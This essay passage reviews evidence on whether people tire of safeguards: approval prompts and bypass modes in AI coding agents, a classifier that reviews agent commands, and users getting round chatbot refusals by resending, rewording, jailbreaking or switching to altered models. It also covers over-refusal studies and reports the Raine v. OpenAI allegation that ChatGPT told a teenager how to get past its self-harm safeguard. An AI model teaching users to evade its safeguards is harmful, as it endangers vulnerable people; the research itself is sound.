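Even if the effect is real and large, it concerns people who see the results of someone else's rule-breaking, so it may not apply to people who repeatedly bypass a safeguard themselves. A developer who clicks Allow isn't breaking a rule, since the prompt exists to let them choose. Clicking through most browser warnings doesn't break a rule either, because the link to proceed is part of the design. People may also see little connection between a prompt about running tests and a company's rules on passwords.

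The theory is more relevant to open workarounds. If a company forbids bypass mode but a new employee sees the whole team using it, Keizer's results suggest that the employee might take other security rules less seriously, such as the one against sharing passwords. The interviews on shadow security describe workplaces where this could happen, but they don't show that breaking one rule leads people to break others.

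### From agent prompts to other safeguards

Suppose a developer approves an agent's prompts all afternoon and then sees a certificate warning in a browser. The prompts were a few lines of text in a terminal, but the warning fills the browser window. In the Batman experiment, clickthrough did not detectably rise for warnings that looked this different from the earlier boxes. So there is little reason to expect the approvals to make the developer much more careless with the warning, though they could have a modest effect.

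The risk is probably greater between products that look alike. If a second coding agent asks for permission in the same terminal, with similar answer choices, the developer may pay little attention to its prompts from the first day. Users could overlook a company's careful, infrequent prompts because a competitor's are constant. The company could reduce the problem by making its most important requests look different, but only until other companies copy the design.

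Dismissing ordinary notifications may also make people more likely to ignore warnings. The score boxes in the Batman task had a single button and contained no warning, yet people who had dismissed 14 of them clicked through more of the similar-looking warnings. Removing the override from every safeguard would not prevent this carry-over, because people would still dismiss ordinary notifications.

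It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Participants in the Batman task saw the warning seconds after the last score box. In the five-day scanner study, people recovered roughly half of each day's lost attention overnight, so a weekend away from agent prompts might remove much of any carry-over.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people become more careless with other safeguards after clicking past agent prompts than after only seeing them.

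## Permission prompts and bypass modes in AI coding agents

There is more evidence on whether people stop heeding the agent's own prompts. Companies can count how often users approve, and experimenters can include a dangerous command among harmless ones. In the largest such test, people approved most of the dangerous commands, but it is much less clear that earlier approvals had made them careless.

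### What the agent asks and how to stop it asking

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read and search files freely, but it must ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. A user who tires of these prompts can stop them in several ways, some of which remove far more protection than others.

The mildest bypass is to answer "yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, this approval lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but is permanent within the project for a shell command. A developer who approves a shell command this way when tired on Friday won't be prompted for it in that project on Monday, even if they are more alert by then.

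Users can also write allow-rules, which list commands the agent may run without asking. A rule for `npm test` is fairly narrow, but a rule for every command that starts with `python` lets the agent run any Python script, whatever the script does.

Some prompts make a broad permission very easy to grant. Zhong and colleagues reproduce one that Codex displayed after a user asked it to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a script of several chained commands and offered an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option would also have let Codex use the command to edit other files later without asking.

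*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with permissions for whole tools. A user lets an agent search for prices in a sales folder, and the same permission later covers a search of their entire home directory. The researchers call this gradual widening "consent erosion". It can happen even to someone who reads every prompt, because the agent doesn't ask again before the wider search. In their study of 16 people, participants chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often when it covered a limited set of actions as when it covered the whole tool. People evidently want fewer prompts, but many don't want to approve a whole tool to get them.

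Other settings apply to a whole session. According to Anthropic's documentation, accept-edits mode lets the agent edit files and run common file commands, including `rm`, within the project without asking. Bypass mode removes nearly all prompts, but rules that forbid particular actions still apply, and by default the agent has to ask before the most destructive deletions.

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* criticises commercial agents for tending to offer such AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to nearly all interactive sessions, so people who want to review actions themselves now have to choose Manual mode. Most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from people who were still answering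 prompts.

### What Anthropic's usage figures show

Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code when it announced the change in August.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
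| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

In March, Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93%. Neither post specifies which users, prompts or dates its rate covers, so the difference may not be a real rise. Even a real rise might only mean that newer models proposed fewer bad commands.

Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, and suggests that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, since plans are written in ordinary language and appear much less often. But users reject a plan in Claude Code by choosing "keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so many of these rejections may be requests for revisions. Rejecting routine permission requests, such as those to run tests, at the same rate would also make it hard for a developer to get much done.

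The figures on allow-rules are more worrying. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same thing in practice. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent do nearly anything. In the second, about half of them did, or a quarter of all users. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

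The 62% figure counts someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for the test suite the same as someone who switched off every prompt. The share of sessions in bypass mode is easier to interpret, though some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines with nothing valuable to damage. These figures show that many people skip prompts, but not whether doing so makes them less careful with the prompts that remain.

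### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August announcement also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

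The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier, the model that reviews commands in auto mode, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Therefore, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
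|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers were also less likely to reject the commands that got past the classifier: they rejected 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. In this test, having a person check whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

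A reviewer has to allow harmless commands as well as catch dangerous ones, because rejecting every prompt would make the agent useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment. In a separate test on its employees' work, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it probably wasn't succeeding by blocking everything. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was persuading customers to accept the classifier, but a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to dismiss on those grounds.

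### Did the testers become less careful?

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence so far that approval fatigue makes people worse at catching dangerous commands.

As in the imaginary Office A, however, compliance was already low before it declined. If testers had kept catching 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

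The decline may also reflect differences between the testers who saw the planted command early and those who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say how the experimenters chose when to plant it. If they chose at random, the two groups should be similar. But if the command always came halfway through a session, only testers who got through at least 100 prompts would see it after 50, and they may have been fast clickers from the start. If fast clickers always catch 5% of dangerous commands and everyone else always catches 17%, the results could show the same decline without anyone becoming less careful.

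Chance is a less likely explanation, although Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group. Given the overall rate of 13.6%, there were at most about 300, unless testers did better in the middle of a session than at the beginning. If there were 100, a rate of 5% would mean five catches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which is still below 17%.

Even with random placement, the cause would be uncertain, because testers who had seen 50 prompts had also worked longer and may have been tired or keen to finish. The experiment had no group that worked equally long with fewer prompts. Some testers may also have reasonably inferred, after 50 harmless requests, that the next would be harmless too. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting the next event from a run of past ones, gives a 1 in 52 chance that the next request is dangerous.

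The low overall rate may not apply to developers protecting their own work. These testers had almost nothing at stake, so by Herley's rule they had little reason to read the prompts. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, or made them feel safe, as it did some participants in the laboratory studies of browser warnings. The drop is more informative than the overall rate because the setting was equally artificial early and late.

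A session is also much shorter than the months over which people worry about erosion. Attention partly recovered overnight in the five-day scanner study, so testers who were down to 5% by the end of a session might have done better the next morning. To find out, a company would need to plant dangerous commands occasionally and at random in the same developers' work for several months.

### People who expect threats

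People do much better when they are looking for danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66% of the threats. About a third of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, and players knew their task was to find them.

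| Type of threat in the game | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running hostile code | contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed about 12% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. The comparison is rough because the people and the commands were different, but the gap is so wide that I doubt ignorance of commands explains most of it.

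 The testers probably weren't looking.

Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands of a run, then more towards the end. Wauters sees this as a possible sign of fatigue, but acknowledges that players may have rushed as time ran out. Runs averaged only about ten decisions, so the game can't show how players would do after 50.

### Commands that are hard to judge

People approve some bad commands simply because many prompts, like the one for `python3 setup.py`, show little about what the command will do. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. Change previews and plain-language plans are more informative, but companies mostly use them for file edits and whole plans, not shell commands.

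Players in Wauters's game missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other threat, approving it 65% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project lists under the name "analyze", and here the script sent data to an outside server. A log just above the prompt showed the script's contents. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same general type. They also blocked harmless commands that looked alarming. They rejected `rm -rf dist/`, which usually only deletes old build files, 45% of the time.

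If reading a prompt can't reveal the danger, then by Herley's rule it isn't worth the time, and more attention wouldn't help. If testers didn't understand the commands, this could explain why they missed so much even early in a session. It explains the decline less well, because not understanding the commands would affect the fifth prompt as much as the sixtieth. But people might learn from the first few dozen prompts that reading them doesn't help, and stop.

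Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of real mishaps and judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted on automatic approval, without anyone examining the command, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A few involved both. Clearer prompts would do little for people who have switched prompts off, although some might have left them on if they had been fewer and clearer.

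The researchers blamed the model in 168 reports and the harness in 218, so user review was far from the only problem. The reports also can't show how much riskier bypass mode is, because people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong.

### What developers say they do

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

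Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands and reading secrets. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Being careful about code apparently doesn't make someone careful about commands, which can do damage that never appears in the code.

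Developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to be less careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

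Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds of action without checking them, including destructive commands. Having something concrete to check may help, or cautious developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to check these actions.

In both surveys, people reported their own behaviour at one point in time. The results show that careless approval is common, but not that the same people do it more often over time.

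### Fewer prompts without more care

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) casts some doubt on the idea that people who see fewer prompts review them better, as would be expected if too many prompts make people careless. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary agent through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

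One group approved or rejected every action. A second group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and then saw a prompt only when a rule required one. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions the second group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points.

"Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Participants had personally approved the other 133. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves.

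Yan compared each design as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing fewer prompts caused the extra approvals. People who had just written rules may have felt protected by them, for example. And 18 prompts are probably too few to produce the fatigue a developer feels after seeing hundreds. But the result suggests that removing two-fifths of the prompts does not by itself make people careful with the rest.

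### Watching instead of approving

Someone who stops reading prompts may still be supervising the agent in another way. According to The Decoder, a study of Claude Code use that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for problems.

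Watching the agent works well when a mistake develops slowly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A deletion can finish before anyone has read the line showing it, so interrupting the agent more often doesn't necessarily make up for having fewer permission prompts.

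The comparison is also between new and experienced users rather than the same users over time, so those who were happy to let the agent run freely from the start may simply have been more likely to stay for 750 sessions.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, because of how today's agents are designed, overseeing them damages the abilities people need to do it well.

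They first argue that users have to pursue their own goals while also judging plans, commands and results that arrive faster than users can read them. Most of these need no intervention, so users start approving passively and lose track of what the agent is doing.

People who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn enough to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as it becomes able to do more by itself.

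Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and train later versions accordingly. Tired users tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so this training could produce agents whose plans are even harder to examine critically.

A loss of skill would be harder to reverse than habituation. A weekend off or a redesigned prompt might restore attention, but neither would teach someone to understand a database command. Skill loss could also affect developers who never bypass a safeguard, because even those who read every prompt carefully might become worse judges of commands after a year of not writing any.

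The evidence for this part of the argument is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation and chatbot use, and they present no measurements of developers getting worse at catching dangerous commands. They describe the feedback loop as a potential one. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within one session, too quickly for skills to fade, so at best it supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim about attention.

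They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The growing number of interruptions by experienced users gives the objection some support, because it suggests people can develop new ways to supervise.

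Another objection is that better AI will make human oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Anthropic's classifier, though, already did far better than the testers on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. As classifiers take over routine approvals, those people will get less practice, and the commands that reach them may increasingly be ones the classifier can't classify. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

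## Chatbot refusals that users know how to get round

Loss of attention is the main worry with browser warnings and agent prompts, but it matters much less with chatbot refusals. A permission prompt leaves the decision to the user, so an inattentive user can let a dangerous action through. After a refusal, the user gets no answer without trying again.

Refusals could still lose their effect because users who get past them are rewarded with an answer. A chatbot has no official override, but a second attempt sometimes works. Users can reword a request, send it again, since models' output is partly random, or take it to another company's model with different rules. Each success gives the user a reason to try again after the next refusal. Success may not need to be frequent, because habits that are rewarded only occasionally can be slow to fade.

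People comply with a refusal by dropping the request or accepting any safer help the model offers. Compliance would have eroded if people who had got past earlier refusals became less likely to accept later ones. No published study appears to have measured this directly, but two 2026 studies examined what people did after refusals in real conversations.

### What story writers did next

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied how people revise their requests for stories. They used WildChat, a collection of about 4.8 million conversations between OpenAI models and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They found 275,635 story prompts in English, of which 43.5% were explicit, mostly sexually. Models refused about 23% of the explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others.

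The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording and linked each one to the most similar earlier prompt. This produced 24,291 trees, each with an original request at its root and later versions branching from it. A tree can span several conversations, so it can include prompts from people who opened a new chat to try again.

After a model refused a sensitive request, 17% of the next prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after it answered. People also resend successful prompts to get another version of the story, so refusal could plausibly account for only the difference of nine percentage points. The comparison is between prompts by the same users, so the difference can't be explained by persistent people being refused more often. It could still reflect differences between the requests, as people may care more about the stories that models tend to refuse.

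For the average user, about 36% of resent requests were not refused again. Among people who had retried both in a new conversation and in the same one, 28% of resends in a new conversation succeeded, compared with 7% in the same conversation. A user who resends a few refused requests will therefore probably see at least one succeed, and such occasional rewards could sustain a habit of resending.

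### Whether refusals teach jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what it would otherwise refuse. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 83.1% of first jailbreak prompts had no similar request before them. They concluded that people usually start with a jailbreak rather than resort to one after a refusal. If refusals taught people to write jailbreaks, we would expect most jailbreaks to come after an ordinary request had failed.

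One reading is that people learn little about jailbreaking from refusals. Most people who are refused either accept it or send the same request again, and the people who write jailbreaks would have written them anyway.

Alternatively, these users may have already learned elsewhere to expect refusals. Someone whose requests failed on ChatGPT last month might open today's conversation with a jailbreak. They might also have copied it, much as Chrome users copied the keyword for bypassing certificate warnings. The researchers found near-identical prompts from many internet addresses. They thought the simplest explanation was a single user switching networks, but some of the prompts may have come from a shared source such as a forum. They also suspect that WildChat attracted people who wanted to make forbidden requests anonymously, and such people would be especially likely to have prior experience.

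The way the researchers built the trees also makes the 83% hard to interpret. Two prompts normally had to share at least half of their three-word sequences to belong to the same tree. If a model refuses a 60-word request and the user resends it with 100 words of new text in front, the two versions share about 37% of their sequences (58 of 158). The new version would probably start its own tree, and the researchers would count it as an opening move even though it followed a refusal. Some of the 83% may therefore be reactions to refusals.

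The remaining 17% are not clear evidence of learning either, because the earlier request in the tree may have succeeded. Researchers would need to follow people from their first refusal onward to tell the two readings apart.

### Measuring how many people give up

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, asked whether a refusal makes people leave the conversation. Models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make them may be quicker to leave anyway, so simply comparing users who were refused with those who weren't would be misleading.

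The solution uses the randomness of language models. In one set of conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an identical story request appeared ten times, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. Chance largely determined which users got a refusal, as random assignment would in an experiment.

Few prompts have exact copies, so Kireyev used statistical models to make two predictions for each conversation from the content of the first prompt and a score for how risky it was. One prediction, *m*, is the chance that the user would send another message if the model answered. The other, *e*, is the chance that the model would refuse. *Y* is 1 if the user did send another message and 0 if not, and *p* is the share of all conversations that began with a refusal. Each conversation then contributes one number:

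- if the model refused: (*Y* − *m*) ÷ *p*
- if the model answered: −[*e* ÷ (1 − *e*)] × (*Y* − *m*) ÷ *p*

The average of these numbers is the estimated effect of a refusal on the people who received one. The first line measures how far refused users fell short of the prediction. The second corrects that prediction using people who got an answer, giving more weight to those whose prompts looked likely to be refused. In large samples, the estimate is accurate if either the predicted outcomes or the predicted chances of refusal are accurate.

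For GPT-4 Turbo, *p* was 0.163. One refused user had a predicted 29.3% chance of continuing but left, which contributes −0.293 ÷ 0.163, or about −1.8. Another user sent the same request and got an answer, but also left, despite a predicted 37.1% chance of continuing. With *e* at 0.497, that conversation contributes about +2.2, which raises the estimate because it suggests that people who make this request often leave whether or not they are refused. The average over all 36,410 conversations was −0.134, so a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 13.4 percentage points.

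Kireyev applied this method to 15 models, using WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public demonstration site. Some models appeared in more than one sample, and 13 combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals lowered the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six showed no clear effect. These are some of the results:

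| Model and sample | Dates of conversations | Change in share who continued, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | April–June 2023 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | November 2023–March 2024 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | January–May 2024 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, from general traffic | August–October 2024 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
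| GPT-4o, from a sample of risky prompts | August–November 2024 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, from a sample of risky prompts | April–July 2025 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, from a sample of risky prompts | June 2023–February 2024 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

These drops are large in relative terms, because most people leave after one exchange anyway. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the study's figures imply that about 31% of refused users would have continued if they had received an answer, but only about 21% did. Across the seven combinations with a clear effect, refusals reduced the number of people who continued by a quarter to a half.

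The apparent shrinking of the effect with newer models doesn't show that users had stopped minding refusals, because the intervals for the three GPT-4 versions overlap and each version had different users. The result for GPT-4.1 mini is even less informative. Its interval is so narrow that only about 1% of refused users can have sent a second message, so a refusal could hardly have lowered the share further.

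The method assumes that the two predictions account for everything that affects both the chance of refusal and the user's decision to leave. It also counts people as leaving if they open a new conversation and ask again. That could be a serious problem, because in the story study, which used the same WildChat logs, 94% of the prompts that followed from an earlier one were in a different conversation. The figure is probably lower for requests in general, because the story study excluded revisions requested within a chat. Even so, some of the people who seemed to give up had probably just started again.

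### The users who persisted

The models in those 13 combinations refused about 22,000 opening requests, and users sent another message in 3,046 of these conversations, or 14%. Of the written follow-ups, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% tried a jailbreak or something similar. So jailbreak attempts immediately followed fewer than 3% of refusals, at least within the same conversation.

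After an answer, 6.5% of follow-ups looked like jailbreaks, compared with 20% after a refusal. The gap may partly be a reaction to refusal, but the comparison doesn't include the adjustments described above, and people whose requests get refused may be more willing to use jailbreaks from the start.

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate's uncertainty range includes no effect or a drop. In about 78% of their written follow-ups, they retried the request or escalated to a jailbreak. Kireyev attributes the result to a persistent group of users who sent many similar requests. Comparing only conversations by different people reduced the estimate from 8.2 points to 1.9.

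These users responded to refusals by trying to get round them. They may have learned to do this from earlier successes, like the staff of Office B in the invented example, whose compliance fell with experience. Or they may have been testing the model's limits from their first day, like the staff of Office A, who never complied much. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't track each person's successes and later behaviour.

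The same randomness could settle the question, because some people who resend a refused request succeed by luck and others fail. If those who succeeded were more likely than those who failed to resend after their next refusal, succeeding probably made them more persistent. The WildChat logs might contain enough repeat users to test this.

Both datasets are also old for this field. LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from April to August 2023. The WildChat conversations in Kireyev's study end in July 2025, and the models in the story study range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and o1-mini. All of these models predate GPT-5, so resending may work much more or less often today, though people's willingness to try again may have changed less.

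### Refusals of harmless requests

Many people first try to get round a refusal because the chatbot wrongly refused a harmless request, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. This kind of false alarm is called an over-refusal.

Suppose nine in ten of the requests that a model refuses from a particular user are harmless. When the user rewords a refused request and gets an answer, they are usually correcting the model's mistake, and they would be right to conclude that most refusals they get are errors. But they have also learned how to get answers to the harmful requests, and they may not recognise which ones are harmful.

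Developers have found it hard to reduce either harmful answers or needless refusals without increasing the other. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites an earlier test of 32 models, in which safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order for safety as for refusing harmless requests. The result describes the models of the time and doesn't rule out that better training could reduce both errors.

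Their own experiment tested a less obvious kind of over-refusal. They used a language model to generate 1,290 cases in which someone asks for help getting round a rule, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. Some of the rules were fair, as a control. The rest were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or deserved an exception. Across 18 configurations of recent models, including versions of Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the models declined to help with 75.4% of requests about the second group. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still didn't help.

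Not all of these refusals are clear mistakes. Someone who breaks an unjust rule may still be punished for it, and a model can't check the user's account of the rule. To limit this problem, the researchers kept only cases where a reasonable person would immediately see the injustice. Their results still suggest that over-refusal remained common in 2026, at least for requests that involve breaking rules.

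Users dislike refusals on ethical grounds more than those caused by a technical limit. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see replies from two models and choose the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. People were more forgiving when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

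The pattern suggests that users distinguish refusals they can understand from ones that seem arbitrary. A refusal with a low score may still be right, since people asking for something dangerous would also prefer an answer.

A refusal's wording may also affect whether people try again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Most of the refusals were explicit, and most models usually justified them by calling the request wrong rather than citing their developer's rules. The researchers suggest that the reason a model gives may influence whether users change their behaviour, distrust the model or just rephrase the request. They didn't test this, but an AI company could do so fairly cheaply.

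### Moving to a model that refuses less

Someone who is tired of refusals can also switch to another model. In the conversation logs that Kireyev studied, a person who switches looks the same as one who gives up.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to study competition between models. They statistically modelled whether users make a risky request and which chatbot they prefer given the chance that it will refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more often, which let lower-quality open-source models compete for risky requests. The researchers estimate that proprietary models could gain an even larger share if every developer had to follow the same moderation policy.

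This is evidence that refusals affect which models people prefer, but not that refused users switch to another chatbot. Visitors to LMArena compare two replies on one page, so they can choose the more permissive model without giving anything up. Switching in everyday life may mean paying for another subscription or accepting worse answers to other questions. Many people would presumably keep their usual chatbot and use another only for requests the first one refuses.

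Some people go further and use an open model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses. Anyone can download an open model and run a changed copy on their own computer, where the original developer can't see the requests, add a filter or withdraw the model. Choosing an altered model resembles turning on bypass mode in a coding agent, because one decision removes nearly all later refusals. People have legitimate reasons to use these models, such as writing violent fiction or studying hate speech. It is unclear how many people choose them because another model refused a request, and download counts don't measure this.

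Users who switch models can also make a company's figures misleading. If the most persistent users leave for a more permissive model, the company will record fewer jailbreak attempts even though nobody has become more willing to accept a refusal. Copied barcodes can similarly distort a hospital's override rate.

### Partial answers

The main alternative to a flat refusal is a partial answer, which gives general information but leaves out details that could help someone do harm. A person who asks about a dangerous chemical might learn why it is dangerous and how to store it safely, but not how to make it. People who asked innocently may get all they need, and so have less reason to look for a way round the safeguard.

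Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react to such answers. Each of 480 participants read eight requests, half with an innocent motive and half with a malicious one, and imagined having that motive. They then rated a reply the researchers had prepared. The replies were flat refusals, refusals that gave a reason or suggested something else, partial answers, and full answers.

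Partial answers reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. They did well whichever motive participants had been given, so using them might not require guessing why someone is asking. But participants liked full answers best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a reply is safe.

The experiment was also limited to participants in the United States and conversations of one exchange, and the researchers couldn't check whether people really adopted the motives. Participants rated how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, but couldn't reword a request or go elsewhere. The results show that people resent partial answers less, but not whether they are less likely to try to get round them.

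Kireyev's logs offer a little evidence about how users behave after a refusal. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the share of users who continued the conversation by 16.6 percentage points, and longer ones lowered it by 9.6. More people may have stayed after longer refusals because these gave them something useful, although some were probably still trying to get the original answer.

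Zheng and colleagues defined a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no indication that anything has been withheld. This could explain some of its appeal, but it is also a drawback, because someone with a real need, such as a person checking whether two medicines are safe together, might mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. An answer with its omissions marked would be more honest but might annoy people more. The experiment didn't compare the two kinds of answer.

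OpenAI's approach to partial answers, called "safe-completions", is summarised by Li and colleagues as the model trying to meet the user's underlying need without giving harmful details. This should make some workarounds less useful. A false explanation may be enough to change a model's decision if it decides whether to answer by judging the user's motives, but the explanation should matter less if the limit is on what the answer contains. Some people with good reasons for asking, such as toxicologists, also won't get the details they need unless the developer can verify who they are.

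Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that they rarely gave partial answers. The six reward models they examined, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers lowest. Training may therefore have discouraged chatbots from giving the kind of refusal that people found most acceptable. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since moved towards more graduated replies.

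### Raine v. OpenAI

Partial answers keep the conversation going, which one lawsuit alleges can be dangerous. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then using GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI originally required ChatGPT to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm. The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to let users feel heard and never end the conversation, while still not encouraging or enabling self-harm. They argue that these instructions contradicted each other, and that OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product.

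They also allege that ChatGPT taught Adam how to avoid its safeguards by telling him it could help if he was asking for a purpose unconnected with himself. They say that when it later resisted a question and offered crisis resources, he gave such a purpose, and it answered. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* also reports that the chatbot suggested the workaround.

If this is accurate, the safeguard itself showed Adam how to get round it, so he didn't need to find a trick online or by trial and error. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without stopping the conversations. The company may therefore have had enough information to doubt his explanation, whatever his latest message said. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and a single case can't show how often chatbots do this.

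According to the complaint, the chatbot's answers included specific and harmful details, unlike the partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested. But a chatbot that continues the conversation gives a determined or desperate person more chances to get those details. A flat refusal also has risks, because someone in crisis may feel rejected and stop looking for help.

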